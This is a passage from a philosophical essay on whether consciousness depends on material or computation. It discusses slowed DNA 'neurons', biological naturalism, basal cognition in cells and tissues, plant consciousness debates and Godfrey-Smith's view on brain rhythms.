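Replacing one neuron with a droplet would do no visible harm, since people lose neurons all the time without noticing. But once droplets have replaced a tenth of the neurons, a cell with 1,000 synapses gets about 100 of its signals nearly three hours late. By then the signals that arrived on time have faded, so the late ones cannot combine with them. The person would be unable to speak or breathe long before the surgeons finished. Because behaviour would change, the thought experiment gives no reason to think that experience would survive.

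If the surgeons somehow carried on until every neuron was a droplet, the signals would be in step again, only a million times slower. With inputs slowed to match, the network could go through the same states in the same order as before. A greeting that took one second would take eleven and a half days. Seth notes that the kind of computation Turing defined depends only on the order of steps, not their timing. If the mind is a program, the slow brain has the same mind as the original.

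It is fairly easy to accept that a slow brain could still think, because people who play chess by post are still playing chess. It is much harder to say whether it would feel anything. A pain that takes weeks to register seems strange, but this is weak evidence against feeling, since human intuitions about speed come from human lives. The gradual replacement does not support the view that the slow brain would feel, either, because the person stopped functioning halfway through.

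Chalmers need not accept the example. His argument covers only replacements that respond as neurons do, and he could insist that this includes responding on time. Speed would then be part of the organisation, and a material with the right logic could still be too slow. The thought experiment would rule out slow DNA, but not faster materials.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks that faster materials have a similar problem. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and he sees no sensible way to say how exact the timing in a "perfect" duplicate must be. Even silicon neurons would differ slightly from real ones, and the differences would accumulate. Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to stay within the range of responses the real neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through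 their own activity, so comparing single responses misses how the differences build up. He does not claim this proves that experience would fade, only that the replacement argument gives no reason to think it would stay the same. Ned Block objects more directly that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, it may change even though behaviour does not.

Speed is only one fine-grained property, and DNA is more like neurons in others. Godfrey-Smith had earlier tied sentience to the scale, context and randomness of activity in living cells. Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, argue that existing molecular machines meet these conditions because their activity resembles metabolism in all three respects. If so, a DNA droplet is closer to a neuron than a silicon chip is in these respects, but much further from one in speed. The claim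 that fine detail matters therefore cannot rule a material in or out unless it specifies which details.

### Consciousness and living matter

Biological naturalists reject premise 1, at least for consciousness, if it means that organisation matters and the material does not. They hold that a system's material affects what it does, in ways that matter to having a mind. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, explains that the view does not allow two systems to differ in consciousness if they do exactly the same things inside and out. John Searle, who named the view, held that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states. In Seth's version, only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

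Seth argues that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. His positive argument starts from the fact that living cells continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself. In brains, this upkeep is hard to separate from signalling. For example, some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Seth also thinks that perception works by predicting the causes of sensory signals, and that this ability evolved to keep the body alive. On this account, emotions are partly predictions about the state of the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

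Seth argues that life explains some features of experience, but this does not show that nothing else could. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. The formose reaction illustrates the problem because it stays far from equilibrium and some of its products speed up their own formation. It does, however, rely on pumps and the walls of a tank, while a cell has its own membrane. Seth accepts that life need not be based on carbon, so he too needs an account of what counts as living.

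A DNA computer can be biological in its material without being biological in its activity. Cherry and Qian's classifier is made of the same kind of molecule as genes, but it does not feed, repair itself or maintain a boundary. Seth's argument depends on the activity, not the material. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses a similar argument by Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop, that even living neurons do not bring meaning to a machine that uses them only as a physical medium, without the self-maintenance that gives their activity significance in an animal.

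Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between functionalism and biological naturalism, which they call biological computationalism. They think that brains compute, but in a way that nobody can separate from the material. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, lists three properties of this kind of computation:

- It is hybrid, which means that discrete events such as spikes and continuous processes such as changing voltages affect one another.
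- Its scales are inseparable, so there is no clean division between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it.
- The need to save energy shapes how it works.

Milinkovic does not limit consciousness to carbon-based life. A machine might be conscious if its computing had these properties, but running a better program on an ordinary computer might not be enough.

The three properties are not unique to brains. Seth describes computer chips that Adrian Thompson configured by simulated evolution in the 1990s. Some worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The computation in those chips was inseparable from the material, although the chips were not alive. A bacterium that switches its *lac* operon on and off arguably has all three properties, because single proteins bind and detach while concentrations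 vary smoothly, and it cannot waste energy. If the three properties were sufficient for consciousness, bacteria would probably be conscious. Milinkovic suggests only that the properties may be necessary. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) adds that he and Aru have not fully explained why consciousness should consist in these properties, which brains might just happen to have.

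### Do living things compute at all?

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to a different part of the argument. He argues that the brain is not a biological computer because organisms are not engineered. Evolution, unlike an engineer, has no knowledge, plan or goal. He says a programmable brain would need parts, such as synapses, that someone or something could modify arbitrarily to serve a goal, and he asks who or what would do the modifying. He would rather describe the brain as a developing community of living cells.

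This is a good objection to treating the brain as a machine running software. It is less effective against the claim that a cell computes AND, because that claim requires only a fixed decoding map and the right output for each input. Wolpert and Korbel's definition applies to systems that nobody designed, and in Piccinini's account natural selection can give a system its function, as an engineer would for a machine. Brette could reply that a description may be accurate and still explain little about how an organism copes with its surroundings.

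If Brette is right, the findings about non-neural computation lose much of their relevance to minds. Unless computing has something to do with having a mind, DNA's ability to compute doesn't suggest that it could support one. Functionalism could still be true, because the organisation that matters might not be computational. Seth mentions this possibility and gives continuous electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing neurotransmitters as examples of what such organisation might involve. But premise 2 would then need new evidence, since a DNA circuit that computes XOR is very little evidence that DNA could reproduce the relevant behaviour of an electromagnetic field.

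### Do cells and tissues have simple minds?

If minds depend on computation, some of the systems described so far might already have them:

1. Cells and tissues compute.
2. Whatever computes has a mind, at least to some degree.
3. So cells and tissues have minds, at least to some degree.

The evidence for computation without neurons is good for cells and weaker for tissues, where the logic gates exist only in simulation and the flatworm experiments demonstrate memory rather than logic. The claim that anything that computes has a mind is much too strong, because it would give a mind to a pocket calculator. Researchers who study basal cognition, meaning cognition in organisms without brains, usually rely on a more specific criterion than computation.

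Pamela Lyon has argued since 2006 that biologists should explain cognition starting from the needs of living things rather than from human thought. She defines an organism's cognition as the ways it senses, evaluates and responds to its surroundings in order to survive, grow and reproduce. Her examples include bacteria that swim towards food. *E. coli* is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the last second or so with the few seconds before. If conditions are improving, it swims for longer before it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Chemical marks on its receptors store a record of the earlier conditions. This mechanism involves sensing, a short memory and a choice of action, and the result affects the bacterium's survival.

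Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, goes further and proposes a continuum with no sharp line between true cognition and mere physics. He treats the ability to pursue goals as the core of a self, and measures intelligence by how well a system reaches favourable states while avoiding dead ends. An embryo, for example, can move through a "space" of possible body shapes. Levin cites experiments in which animals developed normally overall although their cells were abnormally large and contained several times the usual amount of genetic material. He recommends testing which approach predicts and controls a system most efficiently. For example, a mechanic has to adjust a clock's parts to change how it runs, but a trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards without knowing how its brain works.

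Using this as an argument for minds everywhere has two problems. First, Levin states that estimates of intelligence depend partly on the observer. If calling a tissue cognitive means that a psychological model of it is useful, the claim can be true without implying that the tissue has a point of view. Second, the continuum does not settle where cognition starts. Cognition could emerge gradually without being present to some degree in the simplest systems. Levin would answer that any particular starting point would be arbitrary, and that biologists would do better to ask what a system can do than whether it should be called cognitive.

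Critics say that this stretches the word "cognition" too far. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that bacteria and plants process information but lack cognition, because the information does not have the kind of content that thoughts have. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, since Adams and Lyon could agree about everything a bacterium does. The disagreement matters more when the claim is about consciousness. Arthur Reber and František Baluška have argued that every living cell is conscious. In 2024 David Robinson, Jon Mallatt and colleagues replied that there was no empirical evidence for this.

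Researchers have had a similar dispute about plants. In 2018 Ken Yokawa and colleagues showed that anaesthetics stop Venus flytraps from closing, and some researchers took such results as a sign of something like consciousness. Critics, including Andreas Draguhn, pointed out that anaesthetics affect membranes and proteins in many kinds of cell, so a trap that stops closing need not have lost any awareness. Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses have brains complex enough for consciousness. But that criterion came from studying animals with brains, so a defender of plant consciousness can object that it assumes the conclusion.

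Someone can accept that all organisms have feelings without accepting premise 2. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, the philosopher Evan Thompson discusses biopsychism, the view that all organisms have feelings but not all matter does. A biopsychist attributes feeling to a bacterium because it is alive, not because it computes, and so can deny that a DNA classifier feels anything. Seth rejects biopsychism because he thinks life is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Levin's idea that selves contain smaller selves conflicts with Putnam's rule about swarms, which would imply that humans could not feel pain if their cells could.

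### What computation leaves out

The argument's second premise should instead name what a system needs besides computation to have a mind. The most common candidates are goals, learning, representation and feeling. The formose reactor, the DNA classifier and regenerating tissue differ greatly on these criteria.

In Levin's sense, a system has a goal if it reaches a particular state despite disturbances, by different routes if necessary. Regenerating tissue does this well, as the tadpoles with scrambled faces showed. The formose mixture settles into a steady state, but the pumps determine that state, and changing the inputs shifts it. A DNA classifier works only once and cannot correct a wrong answer. A thermostat, however, also has a goal in this sense. *From Maps to Metabolism* proposes a stricter requirement, that something must be at stake for the system itself. A thermostat does not meet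 it, because a cold house does not harm the thermostat, but a worm may die if it fails to regrow its head.

Ranking the systems by learning gives a different order. The 2025 DNA network learns in the test tube, whereas a computer did the learning for the formose reactor. Flatworms have a lasting memory of the gap junction blocker, but this is not clearly learning, because growing a second head does not make a worm better at anything. Learning is plausibly only one ingredient of a mind. If it were enough, the DNA network would have a better claim to a mind than a flatworm's skin, which is hard to believe.

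A representation is a state that stands for something and can be wrong. The strands in a DNA classifier stand for pixels and digits only because Cherry and Qian assigned them those meanings, and if the classifier outputs a 7 for a 6, the mistake matters only to the experimenters. The compounds in the formose reactor carry information about its inputs, but nothing inside the reactor uses it. Tissue is the strongest candidate for representation among these systems. Some normal-looking flatworms had a voltage pattern that did not match their bodies but affected what they grew next, so the animals themselves used it. Levin regards the pattern as a memory of a target shape. A sceptic can say it only causes later growth, as a bent stem causes a plant to grow sideways. The case for representation would be stronger if researchers could show that cells compare the stored pattern with the body and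 act on the difference.

No experiment has detected feeling in any of the three systems, and it is unclear what a positive result would look like. In animals, researchers look for signs such as attention, sleep and responses to anaesthetics, but these are of little use for a chemical reactor. That leaves theories, which disagree. Seth's view excludes the reactor and the classifier because they are not alive, and leaves tissue undecided. Putnam's would exclude the same two because they have no preferences or damage sensors. Tissue does respond to damage, but it would also have to prefer some outcomes and learn from experience in Putnam's sense. Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, conjectures that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane might be a physical basis for feeling because it reflects the state of the whole cell. If so, feeling would be very common.

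### The case for nervous systems alone

People who doubt that cells have minds sometimes give a simple reason:

1. Only systems that process information have minds.
2. Only nervous systems process information.
3. So only nervous systems have minds.

Premise 2 is false, because the *lac* operon, DNA networks and electronic chips all process information. Restricting the premise to living things does not help, because the *lac* operon works in living bacteria. Restricting it to learning or to the recognition of large patterns does not help either, because DNA networks do both. Excluding engineered systems as well would rule out the DNA networks, but the premise would then only describe what evolution happens to have produced, which is too weak to show that nothing else could have a mind.

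The conclusion may still be true for another reason. Godfrey-Smith thinks felt experience may depend on the combination of the network of signals between cells and slower electrical rhythms that spread over large parts of the brain and affect the timing of spikes. These rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in flies, bees and octopuses as well as humans. He also thinks they could explain why an experience combines many things at once, such as a sight, a mood and the feel of one's own body, because many influences can alter a single large pattern of activity.

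In the best experiment Godfrey-Smith cites, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed each fly two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies normally attend to the larger object, and a brain rhythm of about 20 to 30 cycles per second kept in time with its flicker. When the researchers used light to activate a reward circuit in connection with the smaller object, the flies attended to that one more often, and the rhythm followed its flicker instead. This connects the rhythm closely with attention, but the researchers changed the reward, not the rhythm, so the rhythm might be a by-product of attention rather than part of how it works. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges this, and mentions human studies in which synchronising a slow rhythm through the scalp improved memory.

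Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, object that theories which assume a neural basis automatically classify organisms without neurons as unconscious. This criticism is fair when a theory makes neurons part of the definition. Godfrey-Smith's proposal gives a reason nervous systems might be special, but nearly all his evidence comes from animals that have them. That evidence can show which features go with attention and sleep in those animals, but not that nothing else would do the same job.

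Some non-neural tissue, such as a bacterial biofilm with its potassium waves, already has part of the combination. As far as anyone knows, biofilms lack a fast network in which particular cells send signals to particular distant cells. Godfrey-Smith suspects that such networks are hard to replace. He suggests that a body coordinated only by chemicals released to every cell would be slow, and that one connected only by gap junctions might be fast but would have trouble rewiring itself through experience. Manicka and Levin's simulated tissue has adjustable gap junctions, so whether rewiring is a problem depends on whether real tissue can adjust them as precisely.

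Godfrey-Smith does not think neurons are strictly necessary either. He allows that people might one day build a device with the same kinds of activity, as long as its hardware physically produced the rhythms instead of only calculating them. Its parts would need something like cell membranes, but it would not have to be fully alive.
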